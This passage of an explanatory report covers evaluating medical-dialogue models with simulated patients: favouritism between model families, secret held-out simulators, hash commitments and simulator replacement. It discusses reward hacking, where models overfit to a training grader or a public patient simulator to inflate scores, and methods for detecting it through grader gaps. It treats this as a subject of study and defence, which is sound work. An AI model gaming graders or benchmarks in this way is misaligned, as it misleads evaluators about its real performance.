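| Replace the simulator periodically | Long-term overfitting and outdated behaviour | Faults that the new simulator inherits | Old and new scores are on different scales |

Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several simulated users. If a builder publishes each simulator's score alongside the average, new results remain comparable with older ones that used only one of those simulators. However, using three simulators requires three times as many consultations, and the average no longer measures the same thing if one is removed.

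Excluding simulators from the evaluated model's own family to prevent favouritism would give a Qwen doctor different patient simulators from a Llama doctor, so the simulators' main effects would no longer cancel when the two are compared. It is better to run every pairing and report how the ranking changes when same-family pairings are left out.

A secret simulator is most useful for spotting changes over time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains the principle for graders by comparing the training grader's scores, during training, with those of a stronger grader from another family. A fixed bias in either grader doesn't change the gap between them, so a widening gap suggests that the model is overfitting to the training grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison with three graders from different companies and gives credit only when all three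 agree. That rule is stricter than relying on a single grader, so some gap is likely even without overfitting. The change in the gap is again more informative than its size.

A benchmark builder could apply this to simulated patients by testing models released before the benchmark, which can't have been trained against its simulator. Suppose these older models score 6 to 10 points higher with the public patient than with the secret one because the public patient is easier. If a newer model scores 17 points higher, its developer may have trained it against the public patient, though an unusual interaction between the model and that patient could also explain the gap. The builder should check with a third simulator before accusing the developer.

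Outsiders have to trust the builder about the secret results. To reduce how much they must take on trust, the builder could put the secret simulator's model name, prompt and settings in a file with a long random number, publish a digest of the file, and release the file itself when the simulator is retired. Anyone could then confirm that the builder had not changed the file. The random number stops people from working out the file's contents early by calculating digests for likely combinations of model, prompt and settings.

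Replacing the simulator periodically gives developers less time to overfit to it, but it is the most disruptive remedy. The builder has to run many of the evaluated models with both the old and new simulators to connect their scores, and even then a simple conversion may fail. When Chang and colleagues changed the simulated customer in their retail tests, some agents gained far more than others, so adding the same number to every old score would have been inaccurate. A fixed schedule also means replacing simulators that still work well. A builder who keeps a secret simulator can instead wait until the gap between scores with the public and secret simulators starts to grow.

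None of these remedies corrects a shared case file. Zhu and colleagues recommend either writing cases from information recorded when the patient arrived or reporting a score based on that information next to the usual one. Reporting both scores would keep new results comparable with old ones, unlike rewriting the cases, and would show how much easier the diagnosis becomes with information recorded later.
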